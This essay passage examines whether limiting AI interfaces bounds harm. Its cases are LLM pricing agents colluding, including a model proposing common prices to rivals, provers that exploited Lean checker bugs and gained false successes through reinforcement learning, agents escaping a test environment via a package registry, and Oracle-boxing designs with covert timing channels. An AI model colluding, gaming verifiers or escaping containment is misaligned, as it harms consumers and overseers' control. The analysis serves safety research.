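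A wider interface allows more obvious collusion. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business and could message its rivals. The model proposed common prices to them and later noted that its price coordination had worked. Removing the message channel would prevent such proposals, but Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices without one.

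### Do stronger learners collude more?

*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues that AI systems should be better than human managers at keeping prices high. Managers forget, lose their tempers and struggle to follow complicated markets, whereas an AI system can process every past price, detect an undercut and calculate the most effective response. A study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu, cited by Fish and colleagues, offers some support. Managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills preferred to undercut.

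In other results, more capable algorithms colluded less. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated algorithms defected to competitive prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, using the instructions that had produced near-monopoly profits. Prices averaged 1.79 and profits averaged 27.19, compared with profits of 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so Δ was about 43%. The newer model still kept prices well above the competitive level, but it colluded less successfully than GPT-4 had. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also changed how the agents received their instructions.

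Differences in capability between sellers don't reliably prevent collusion either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs combining a larger and a smaller language model kept prices high, with the smaller model following the larger one's price. Changing the instructions had a much bigger effect. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini not to collude, prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05, barely above cost and far below the ordinary competitive price.

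So the evidence shows no steady rise in collusion as capability increases. One reason may be that skill can help a program do two opposite things, keep prices high with a partner or profit by exploiting the partner's predictable responses. Collusion also doesn't require much skill. Calvano and colleagues' programs were tables of 3,375 numbers that took a few seconds of computing time to train.

### Limiting prices and limiting signals

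None of these programs acted outside its interface. With fifteen possible prices, a program sends less than four bits per round, and nobody inspecting a single price would find anything wrong. The harm comes from the pattern of prices over many rounds and a rival that responds to them. This is consistent with the interface argument, because the reachable outcomes include the results of every *sequence* of permitted signals. But a designer who checks the signals one at a time will miss the harm.

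Allowing the programs fewer prices does not necessarily reduce collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured how far prices rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. They rose 64% of the way with 15 permitted prices, 33% with 50, and 23% with 200. Fewer prices mean fewer situations to explore, which makes it easier for two programs to coordinate. In Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, where sellers take turns setting prices, a small set of prices also led to stable collusion, while larger sets increasingly led to price cycles that stayed above the competitive level. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Calvano and colleagues still found a Δ of 70% with 100 prices.

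Changing the timing of the signals looks more promising. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that programs collude more when they can detect and react to a rival's current price change, and suggests adding random noise to their update times. This makes high prices less likely but does not rule them out.

A price cap prevents high prices directly. Suppose a regulator capped prices in Calvano and colleagues' market at 1.55, about 5% above the competitive price. Two sellers charging the maximum would earn 0.254 each, a Δ of 27%. No pair of programs could earn more together by setting prices, however capable they were. The regulator would not need to know whether the programs had learned to punish each other or had stopped exploring.

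The programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments already had a price cap of 1.97, but it was above the monopoly price, so it gave customers no useful protection. Commercial pricing tools often let a seller set a maximum price too, but a seller has little reason to choose one that would prevent profitable collusion. A regulator would have to set the cap and keep it up to date, which requires knowing the sellers' costs. If costs rose above the cap, sellers would lose money on every sale. If costs fell a long way, the programs could again keep prices well above the competitive level without reaching the cap.

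## Theorem provers that can only submit proofs to a checker

A proof checker limits what an AI theorem prover can do without anyone having to understand the prover, much as a price cap limits what sellers can charge without anyone having to understand their software. The prover can output anything, but the checker, a separate program, accepts or rejects each proof, and people rely only on the proofs it accepts. If the checker accepts valid proofs and nothing else, greater skill can only help the prover establish more valid theorems, and any attempt to deceive the checker only wastes computing time. Theorem proving therefore looked like one of the best cases for the interface argument. But in 2025 and 2026, AI systems, some with expert help, produced invalid proofs that checkers accepted.

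### How a kernel checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is software in which people or programs write mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Most of the cases below concern one called Lean. Its users usually call *tactics*, small programs that look for the steps the user hasn't written out. Lean's front end turns the result into one long expression that contains the whole proof, and a much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks it.

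In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Suppose a proof applies the rule "if n is even, then n² is even" to the number 6. The rule works like a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is even, and returns a proof that its square is even. The kernel checks that the function has received the number 6 and an expression whose type is "6 is even". If that expression proves something else, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

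This design goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) describes how his approach lets users build proofs with their own code without compromising correctness. This code, called a tactic, may guess, contain mistakes or come from someone who wants to cheat, but at worst it produces an expression that the kernel (the proof checker) rejects. People can therefore trust an accepted proof whoever wrote it, as long as the kernel is correct. They depend on this more than they used to, because some proofs are now too long to read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

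A *soundness bug* is an error that makes a proof checker accept an invalid proof. A single one can be enough to make the checker accept any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, if someone proves that 0 = 1, then for any numbers x and y, x − y = 1 × (x − y) = 0 × (x − y) = 0, so all numbers are equal. People who look for soundness bugs therefore usually try to prove `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold.

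A soundness bug in the checker gives a prover an option that the designers didn't account for. Exploiting the bug is among the prover's reachable outcomes as soon as a programmer writes the faulty code, but it enters the prover's effective action space only when the prover can find and use the bug.

### Proofs that the kernel never approved

The first well-known case, which did not involve a fault in the kernel, came from *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), which introduced two provers from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek tested them on 658 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one had not, which raised the total from 49 to 62. DeepSeek described this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and noticed that the model often used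 certain facts about the sizes of finite sets. Oddly, the smaller model solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs straight away, but only 11 when it first reasoned step by step.

Some of the solutions from DeepSeek's prover were not proofs. They used a Lean tactic that searches the library for useful facts while a person is still working. A finished proof must not contain this tactic, because it leaves a gap (*LeanTree*, 2025). Lean normally prints a warning about the gap, but Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug in older versions of Lean's front end that sometimes suppressed it. Lean then reported success for a theorem that had not passed the ordinary kernel check. They identify at least three such solutions, two to Putnam problems and one to a problem from another benchmark. DeepSeek corrected the affected results in the second version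 of its paper (*Prover Agent*, 2025).

DeepSeek's evaluation relied on the front end's report, which was wrong, though the kernel had not accepted anything false. A designer who counts only the kernel as the prover's interface would miss this route, because the prover's files passed through the front end first.

*LeanTree* suggests that the small model learned the loophole through reinforcement learning, which would have rewarded its false successes. The larger model, with about a hundred times as many parameters, apparently did not learn it.

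Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, later audited the small model's Putnam proofs by listing the assumptions behind each one. Lean records a gap in a proof as a special assumption, so the list exposes the gap even when the warning fails. The audit removed 4 false successes with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128. When a tree search guided the attempts, it removed 11 and 19. With or without the search, the same model produced about twice as many false successes with four times as many attempts. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the difference between the guided and unguided counts to the tree search.

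### Faults in the checkers themselves

In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. Lean's series of soundness bugs began in July.

Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The kernel accepted a certain kind of definition even if it contained an undeclared variable. To exploit this, a hostile program had to run in the same process as the kernel, which is possible because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it. But *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, points out that a hostile program in that position already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

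For this reason, Lean's developers recommend a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted sources. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these. A person first writes the theorem's statement in their own file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and exports it as plain data. Outside that environment, where the submitted code cannot interfere, comparator checks that the exported theorem matches the person's statement and rechecks the proof with the kernel. It can also check the proof with nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. The first July bug did not affect people who used comparator.

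On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, recounts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix ready an hour later.

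While processing one kind of definition, the kernel builds a simpler version for its own use. This step can drop parts of the original, and the kernel never checked the dropped parts. Lean's front end does check them, but a program can pass a definition straight to the kernel. The file had also passed nanoda because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda inspected the part that Lean's kernel ignored, but the version from a week earlier failed to verify a name there. The file was built so that a single faulty expression got past both checkers. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar had shown that one proof can exploit separate bugs in two checkers at once.

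The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three more soundness bugs, which Lean's developers fixed by 10 August. One of them could survive comparator's export step. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three further routes to a proof of `False`, which were fixed on 14 September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them after using the company's internal models. In one, the kernel stored the results of comparisons in a way that could make a later result depend on what it had already compared. In another, a test returned "no" when it should have rejected the input, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard. The last was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for the kernel. A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the data it was tracking, but only on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

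| Fix released | What went wrong | What still caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted an undeclared variable in a definition | Comparator |
| 28 July | The kernel did not check a part that disappeared from a definition | Up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | Three separate errors | Comparator for two, nanoda for the other |
| 14 September | An answer depended on earlier questions | Nanoda |
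| 14 September | A test answered "no" instead of rejecting the input | Probably lean4lean, a checker written in Lean |
| 14 September | A memory counter overflowed | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

Lean also had a flaw outside its kernel, which the security company Trail of Bits announced in September after finding it while using GPT-5.6 for code review. For certain extreme inputs, the compiled code of a function that cuts up text gave a different result from the function's mathematical definition. Lean lets users settle some questions by running compiled code, so the mismatch produced a contradiction, which Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean displayed its usual marks of a finished proof, but its list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code.

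People have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the false disproof.

### Better models, more effort or expert help?

The dates suggest that model capability mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 found no way to prove `False` in Lean's official kernel in March, but people using newer models found several between July and September. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix of 28 July, suggested that the two bugs behind the Collatz file were found so close together because models strong enough to find them had become available.

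A crude search also seems unlikely to have found these flaws. All three September bugs require a deliberately constructed input, and a kernel only accepts or rejects a proof. A search for such inputs gets no feedback on partial success, unlike Thompson's evolutionary search, so understanding the kernel's code helps much more.

But other things changed besides capability. People with relevant expertise took part throughout. Kumar had helped develop a proof checker that was itself formally proved correct, and Gopinathan turned the long Collatz file into a short demonstration of the bug. Each discovery also gave others a reason to look and an idea of where. Several of the August and September fixes concern the same complicated type of definition as the 28 July bug. Vamshi and Yang's audit also shows that an unchanged model can produce more false successes when it makes more attempts.

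Information may also have leaked from one search to another. The Collatz file exploited a nanoda bug that Chen had just reported. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. If it had, it did not need to discover half of what it used.

The record is good evidence that AI systems can now help people find soundness bugs in a mature kernel. It is much weaker evidence about how much of the improvement since March came from the models themselves. To find out, researchers could test an earlier and a later model on the same old version of the kernel, with the same number of attempts and no expert picking out the promising leads. They could partly check the results against the bugs people have since found, provided the later model had not been exposed to reports of them.

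### What a better prover cannot change

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, prove a result that holds at every level of capability for systems made up of a *proposer*, which suggests candidates, and a *verifier*, which checks them. An AI prover paired with Lean's kernel is one such system, and so is an AI agent that tries out attacks on a computer.

Let a be a problem, w a candidate answer, and R(a, w) a check that always finishes and says whether w answers a. In mathematics, a is a statement, w is a possible proof, and R(a, w) holds if w proves a. The problems that have an answer form the set

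Y = {a : there is some w for which R(a, w) holds}

The proposer is a function π, and π(a, k) is its kth candidate for problem a. The budget b(a) is the maximum number of candidates it may try. The combined system H checks π(a, 1), π(a, 2) and so on. It outputs "yes" as soon as a candidate passes and "no" if the first b(a) candidates all fail.

Kang and Kim's *Proposer Independence* result has three parts. First, whenever H answers "yes", the answer is correct, because the verifier has checked a particular w. Second, if no program can decide which problems belong to Y, then H answers "no" to infinitely many problems that have an answer. Third, if H has no budget limit and its proposer eventually tries every candidate, H will solve every problem in Y but run forever on any problem outside Y.

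The second part has a short proof. Suppose H gave a wrong "no" to only finitely many problems. Then a new program could answer "yes" to a stored list of those problems and copy H on all others. It would always be right, so it would decide Y, which contradicts the assumption that no program can. In mathematics the assumption is true, because Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can decide which statements have a proof.

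This argument applies to any proposer that always produces a next candidate, however skilled it is, from a superintelligence to a program that lists all possible files in alphabetical order. A better proposer changes the order in which candidates arrive but not which ones are valid, and its failure to find a valid candidate still does not show that none exists.

The order in which a system submits files can matter a great deal. Suppose a kernel has a soundness bug, and the shortest file that exploits it is 2,000 characters long, in an alphabet of 100 characters. A program that lists files from the shortest upwards would have to try about 10^4000 of them. A model skilled at analysing the kernel's code might need a thousand attempts. The kernel would accept the same files from both, but in practice only the model would submit the harmful one.

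So the interface argument is right about which submissions can succeed, and the capability argument is right about which of them a prover finds in time. A more capable prover finds more valid proofs if the kernel is sound, and may find the flaw sooner if it is not. The theorem also covers an unsound kernel if R(a, w) means "this kernel accepts w as a proof of a" rather than "w is a proof of a". The kernel's "yes" is then still a correct report of what it accepts, but no longer shows that a is true. Once the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, it will accept some proof of every statement.

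The point about failed searches affects the interface side more. To show that a kernel is safe, a designer must show that no file will fool it, because an attacker needs only one that works. Kang and Kim stress that a list of failed attacks can't establish this unless the list is known to be complete. For example, the March search found no proof of `False` in Lean's official kernel, but people reported several within six months.

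A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states, and n is in the billions. The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular kernel is sound.

### Four conditions for a proof of safety

Such a proof can cover every possible input without checking them one by one. It usually relies on an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad outcome. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one. The invariant is the colour of its square, which no diagonal move changes. Engineers have proved the safety of real software in the same way.

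This seems to show that even the worst reachable outcome is tolerable, as the interface argument's fourth premise requires. But Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees anything about the system people actually run, and the proof itself cannot establish any of them.

The first is that the verifier must be sound. The Lean bugs of 2026 show how this can fail.

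The second is that the theory used for the proof must be consistent. Suppose a theory proves that a program is safe, but the program is not. Then some run of the program does something forbidden. Anyone can check that run step by step, so the theory can also prove that the run exists, which contradicts its proof of safety. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust is always needed. Kang and Kim still regard this as progress, because every proof in the theory relies on a single assumption that mathematicians have studied for a century. None of the Lean bugs calls this assumption into question. De Moura describes the bug of 28 July as an error in the implementation, not a hole in Lean's theory.

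The third condition is that the formal definitions must mean what people think they mean. A kernel can check that a program satisfies a specification called "no escape", but not that the specification covers everything a person would call an escape. Such mistakes are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on versions of five well-known sets of formal problems and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the computer could certify a defect, such as a counterexample to a statement provers were supposed to prove. Some problems were wrong because subtraction in Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. In another problem, the assumptions contradicted each other, so a prover could derive the required conclusion without solving the intended problem.

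Last, the mathematical model must match the deployed system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim explain that the agents got out through a package registry, the one component with limited internet access. OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that the registry could only fetch software packages, but it could also send other requests. A proof of safety based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Similarly, someone could prove that the heat lamp's controller affects only the room's temperature by using a model in which lamps give off no light.

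Pure mathematics needs only the first three conditions, because the numbers in a theorem have no physical wiring that a model could leave out. An AI system that only proves theorems is therefore easier to bound than one that controls equipment, as long as the people who read the theorems don't apply them to equipment.

### Several checkers and fast repairs

A defender of the interface argument can accept the whole record and still be encouraged. The argument bounds what a system can do only if someone has shown its interface to be safe, and nobody had shown this for Lean's kernel. The kernel is a small, fixed target for its developers to work on, whereas nobody can list everything that a future prover might try.

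Kang and Kim mention three ways to strengthen a kernel: keeping it small enough for people to check, running proofs through an independent verifier, and proving the kernel correct in another theory. A smaller kernel has fewer places for mistakes, but it still relies on other software, as the memory counter showed. In September, Lean's developers began requiring a newer version of the library that handles large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

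Independent checkers work very well against honest mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the faulty proofs that people submit by accident. If their errors are unrelated, only one such proof in 100 million gets past both. This calculation doesn't apply to a prover that looks for errors, since it can design one file to exploit faults in both checkers. Lean's guidance for untrusted proofs warns that a single bug might affect all the checkers at once, but Kumar's file used a different bug in each.

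The checkers are also less independent than their number suggests. Lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel in July, because its developers had copied the design of the relevant part. Nanoda accepted one of the bogus proofs from September. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes an experimental checker that started as a copy of nanoda, so the two probably share some mistakes. The experimental checker rejected all 49 invalid proofs in the arena's tests, but those tests cannot cover a fault that nobody has found yet.

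Even so, nanoda caught both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from the first September bug. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the second bug, and the third did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime. A person who had run each file through current versions of all these checkers would probably have rejected every file. A more capable prover might combine more bugs in one file, but for each additional checker it would have to find another flaw and make it work alongside the others.

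A proof that the kernel is correct would remove the need to guess how many flaws remain, and the lean4lean project is working towards one. Such a proof would depend on the same conditions as any other proof of safety, and the compiler and hardware would also have to run the kernel as its designers modelled it.

Fast repairs help more in mathematics than in many other fields. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault behind Trail of Bits' false proof about three hours after the report, and the remaining disagreement between definition and compiled code within five days. Because a proof doesn't change, people can then recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel and withdraw any that fail, whereas they can't recall a message that has already persuaded someone. But a repair only deals with a bug that someone has reported, so a prover that finds a bug and doesn't disclose it can keep using it.

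### Who a false theorem can harm

A false theorem harms only those who rely on it. Two checkers wrongly accepted Kumar's disproof, but the worst consequence was some extra work for people who maintain proof software. People scrutinized the disproof immediately because it contradicted a famous conjecture. They would scrutinize a false lemma deep inside a proof of 13 million lines much less.

Submitting a proof as an ordinary Lean file can do harm in another way, because programs in the file can perform any action when Lean runs them. The Lean Language Reference warns that building a hostile file can compromise the user's computer. A prover that sends Lean files therefore has a much wider interface than one that sends exported proofs, although people would call both theorem provers. Getting the narrow interface that Yudkowsky has in mind for an oracle that only proves theorems would require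 removing the ability to run code, or confining it as comparator does.

Errors in proof checking matter more when people use theorems to decide which software to trust. Suppose a hospital installs a program on its infusion pumps because a kernel has accepted a proof that the program never exceeds a maximum dose. If the proof exploits a soundness bug in the kernel, a patient could receive an overdose even though the prover only submitted a file. The hospital could lower the risk by running the proof through several checkers. It could also fit each pump with a mechanical flow limit, which would hold even if the theorem were false.

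## Question-answering systems limited to a few bits of output

A theorem prover that submits whole proofs still sends a lot of text out of its computer. Its designer could keep the proofs inside and release only the checker's verdict, which is a single bit. Systems like this are a restricted form of Oracle, or question-answering AI. They are the strongest case for the interface argument because a person can list every message the system can send.

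### From free answers to one verified bit

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in which Alice defends Oracles and Bob looks for ways they could go wrong. Alice adds restrictions to the design after most of Bob's objections, and most of these restrictions also make the system less useful.

She starts with an *Oracle*, an AI that answers questions freely but does nothing else. Bob replies that "doing nothing except answering questions" is hard to define precisely enough to make it an AI's goal. If the designers get the goal wrong, the answers may serve some other purpose. He also thinks the design gives up much of the benefit, because a *Genie*, an AI that carries out orders in the world, might protect people from other dangerous AI systems. An Oracle could match this by writing the program for a Genie, but such an Oracle would be no easier to build safely.

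Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link for its answers. This rules out physical sabotage and any useful work that needs hands. Bob worries that the AI could send messages through radio waves from the computer's own circuits, so Alice runs it inside three nested simulations and tells it nothing about its hardware. Without feedback or detailed knowledge of the machine, the AI would struggle to do this. Withholding that knowledge barely reduces its usefulness, because few people would want to ask it about its hardware.

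A person still reads the answers, and the AI might manipulate that person. Researchers disagree about how much intelligence helps with persuasion. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, mention informal experiments in which one person played an Oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it, and succeeded surprisingly often. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that intelligence helps much, and point out that an adult's intelligence is of little use in getting a toy away from a child.

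Alice first proposes not telling the AI about humans, which would rule out most questions about medicine or politics. Bob thinks it could deduce a lot about humans from its own code. Alice then limits the answer to a few bits, which is too short for a persuasive speech but also too short for an explanation or a design. Bob notes that the timing of the answer carries information too. If a one-bit answer can arrive at any second within about 17 minutes, its timing has 1,024 possible values and adds ten bits. Alice fixes the time of the answer, so people lose the benefit of a quick reply.

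Alice suggests using the remaining bits to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob asks how anyone could trust the answer, since an AI with a bad goal might pick the policy that helps a hostile AI take over later. Alice doubts that the answering AI could coordinate with systems that don't exist yet, but Bob insists that it could. One bit would be enough to help the hostile AI, because people would adopt the chosen policy themselves.

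Alice's final design removes the AI's choice between answers. People write down a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A checker reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody sees the proof. If the checker has no soundness bug, even a superintelligence cannot produce a 1 for a statement that has no proof. Bob agrees that this system might work but says it is now useless.

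The AI can still influence people in one way, by withholding a proof it has found. The resulting 0 looks the same as a failed search. If people choose their next theorem based on which searches have failed, the AI could steer them towards a particular theorem. This gives it at most one bit of influence per question, and none when the theorem has no proof. People could reduce its influence further by fixing their list of questions in advance.

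### Is a single verified bit useless?

Alice suggests using such an oracle to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how settling it would save the world. He estimates that the oracle would advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on AI by only a week or a month. The hard part of that work is thinking of the right theorems, and proving them comes later.

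An AI system has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Alice's example. Hutchison (2026), in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude for about 41 days. The computer-checkable version is 17 million lines long, and the checking tool's maintainers confirmed it within a day.

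A provability oracle with the same skill would have output only a 1 instead of the full proof, which comes to more than five billion bits at forty characters a line. Mathematicians could not learn a new method from the 1 or reuse part of the argument. But they could use it to remove the condition from the many theorems they have proved that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

So the oracle would be useful to mathematicians, as Bob accepts. By "useless" he means that it would not protect the world from AI, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute that. Software is a better counterexample. People often know exactly what they want to prove about a program, such as that no input can make it reveal a password. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people produce far more formally verified software, and so prevent attacks by both humans and AI systems. For a program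 written by people, a trustworthy answer of 1 would provide much of what they need.

People could also build longer answers from many single bits. Suppose they want a circuit that meets a formal specification, and several designs do. They could ask whether the alphabetically first of the shortest designs starts with a 0, then about its second digit, and so on. A design of 10,000 bits would take about 10,000 questions. The specification fixes every answer, so the AI cannot choose among the designs and can only fail to prove an answer.

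Some of these proofs might be too long to write down, because they have to show that no earlier design works. A partial remedy is an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks the prover a series of random questions and almost certainly catches a false claim.

This method recovers much of the lost usefulness, but people end up building a circuit they didn't design. If their specification doesn't mention radio emissions, the first design on the list may happen to produce them. Bob is even more worried when Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems as well as prove them. The AI could then choose among a huge number of outputs and use that choice to influence how people design future AI systems.

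### Choosing from a fixed list

Proof cannot settle many useful questions, such as which company's shares will rise most next week. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *low-bandwidth Oracle*, which picks its answer from a list that people have prepared. They assume the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its reward is highest if it escapes, and at least one possible output would lead to its release. The safeguard is to leave every such output off the list, for example by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones.

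In the shares example, the list L contains the companies on a stock exchange. After a week, the Oracle receives the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here o is the chosen company, |L| is the number of companies, and r(o) is the rank of o by performance. With 101 companies, choosing the best earns 1, the 26th-best earns 0.75, and the worst earns 0.

An Oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer, because an Oracle rewarded over many questions might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together lead to its release. Pricing algorithms pose a similar problem, since the harm comes from the sequence of prices and each price looks harmless on its own.

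Short messages from several Oracles can also combine into a longer one that nobody has examined. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each would choose from 32 safe messages, but together they could produce 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

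An answer can also bring about the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies. When people see the Oracle's prediction, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the Oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. The only prediction that comes true is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy would therefore learn to predict 10.5, which would raise the company's profit by 75%.

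Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual Oracle* avoids this problem because it is rewarded only in rare trials in which nobody sees its answer. It therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In their experiment, a small neural network trained this way reached an error of zero in those trials, but its error stayed above zero when the public saw its predictions. The low-bandwidth Oracle lacks this protection, so they advise against asking it questions where naming an unlikely outcome would make that outcome likely.

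*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) also warns that an Oracle's advice can change the events it concerns. It cites an argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an Oracle adds little safety if its goals conflict with those of its users. A short list of permitted answers weakens that argument, because the list leaves out persuasive messages. But the list only has to exclude answers that lead to the Oracle's escape. An Oracle that recommends which research project to fund, another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, could meet this requirement and still direct money to a project with dangerous results.

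### How much one bit can control

Control theory gives an exact limit on one thing that a few bits can do. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control by how far it reduces a system's entropy, the uncertainty about its state in bits. They prove that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_closed is the reduction achieved by a controller that observes the system before acting, and ΔH_open is the best reduction a controller can achieve without observing it. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, or how much the controller has learned by observing. Each bit the controller learns therefore adds at most one bit to the best reduction possible without observation.

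Touchette and Lloyd's example is equivalent to a coin under a cup. The coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so there is one bit of uncertainty, and the controller can turn it over or leave it alone. If the controller cannot see the coin, neither action makes the result more predictable. If it can, it turns the coin over whenever it shows tails, so the result is always heads, and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the controller sees the coin through a camera that is wrong one time in ten, it gets only 0.53 bits of information, and the result is heads nine times in ten.

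| Available actions | What the controller sees | Bits gathered | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the coin or leave it | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Turn the coin or leave it | The coin, with 10% errors | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Turn the coin or leave it | The coin, without errors | 1 | 1 |
| Put the coin down heads up | Nothing | 0 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the controller needs no information because its action has the same result whichever way the coin started.

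The limit also applies to people who act on an Oracle's answer. Suppose a hidden dial is at one of 1,024 equally likely positions, and people can turn it by any number of steps. They need ten bits of information to be sure of setting it to zero. A one-bit answer could narrow the possible positions to 512, which leaves nine bits of uncertainty, and no Oracle could do better with one bit, however intelligent.

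But in a particular situation, one bit of information can reduce uncertainty by over one bit more than people could have managed blindly. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that ΔH_open must be the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. For example, suppose a switch is equally likely to be in position A, B, C or D, which is two bits of uncertainty. One button moves the switch from B to A and otherwise does nothing. Another button swaps A with C and B with D, then does the same as the first button.

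Pressing either button blindly removes only half a bit. But if people learn whether the switch is in the first pair or the second, they can press the correct button and the switch will always end up at A, which removes both bits. The bound still holds, because the first button would remove one bit if the switch were equally likely to be at A or B.

### Why the bound does not limit harm

Entropy measures how predictable a result is, not how harmful it is. The controller that always gets heads could just as easily always get tails, and it would remove the same one bit of uncertainty even if tails opened the gates of a dam above a town. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy.

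*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to more general cost functions. A cost function can represent harm more directly, but the value of a bit then depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a health ministry plans to give one of two vaccines to ten million people and asks an Oracle which is safer. One vaccine would kill one person in a million and the other one in a thousand, so the Oracle's one-bit answer decides between 10 deaths and 10,000. With a hundred million people, a one-bit answer would decide between 100 deaths and 100,000.

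The consequence ceiling of such an Oracle is the worst result of anything people would do in response to an answer it is allowed to give. In this example, it is the 10,000 deaths that the worse vaccine would cause. Capability changes how likely that outcome is, but not how bad it is. An Oracle that answered at random would choose the worse vaccine half the time, while a highly capable one could choose it every time if it had a bad goal, or never if it had a good one.

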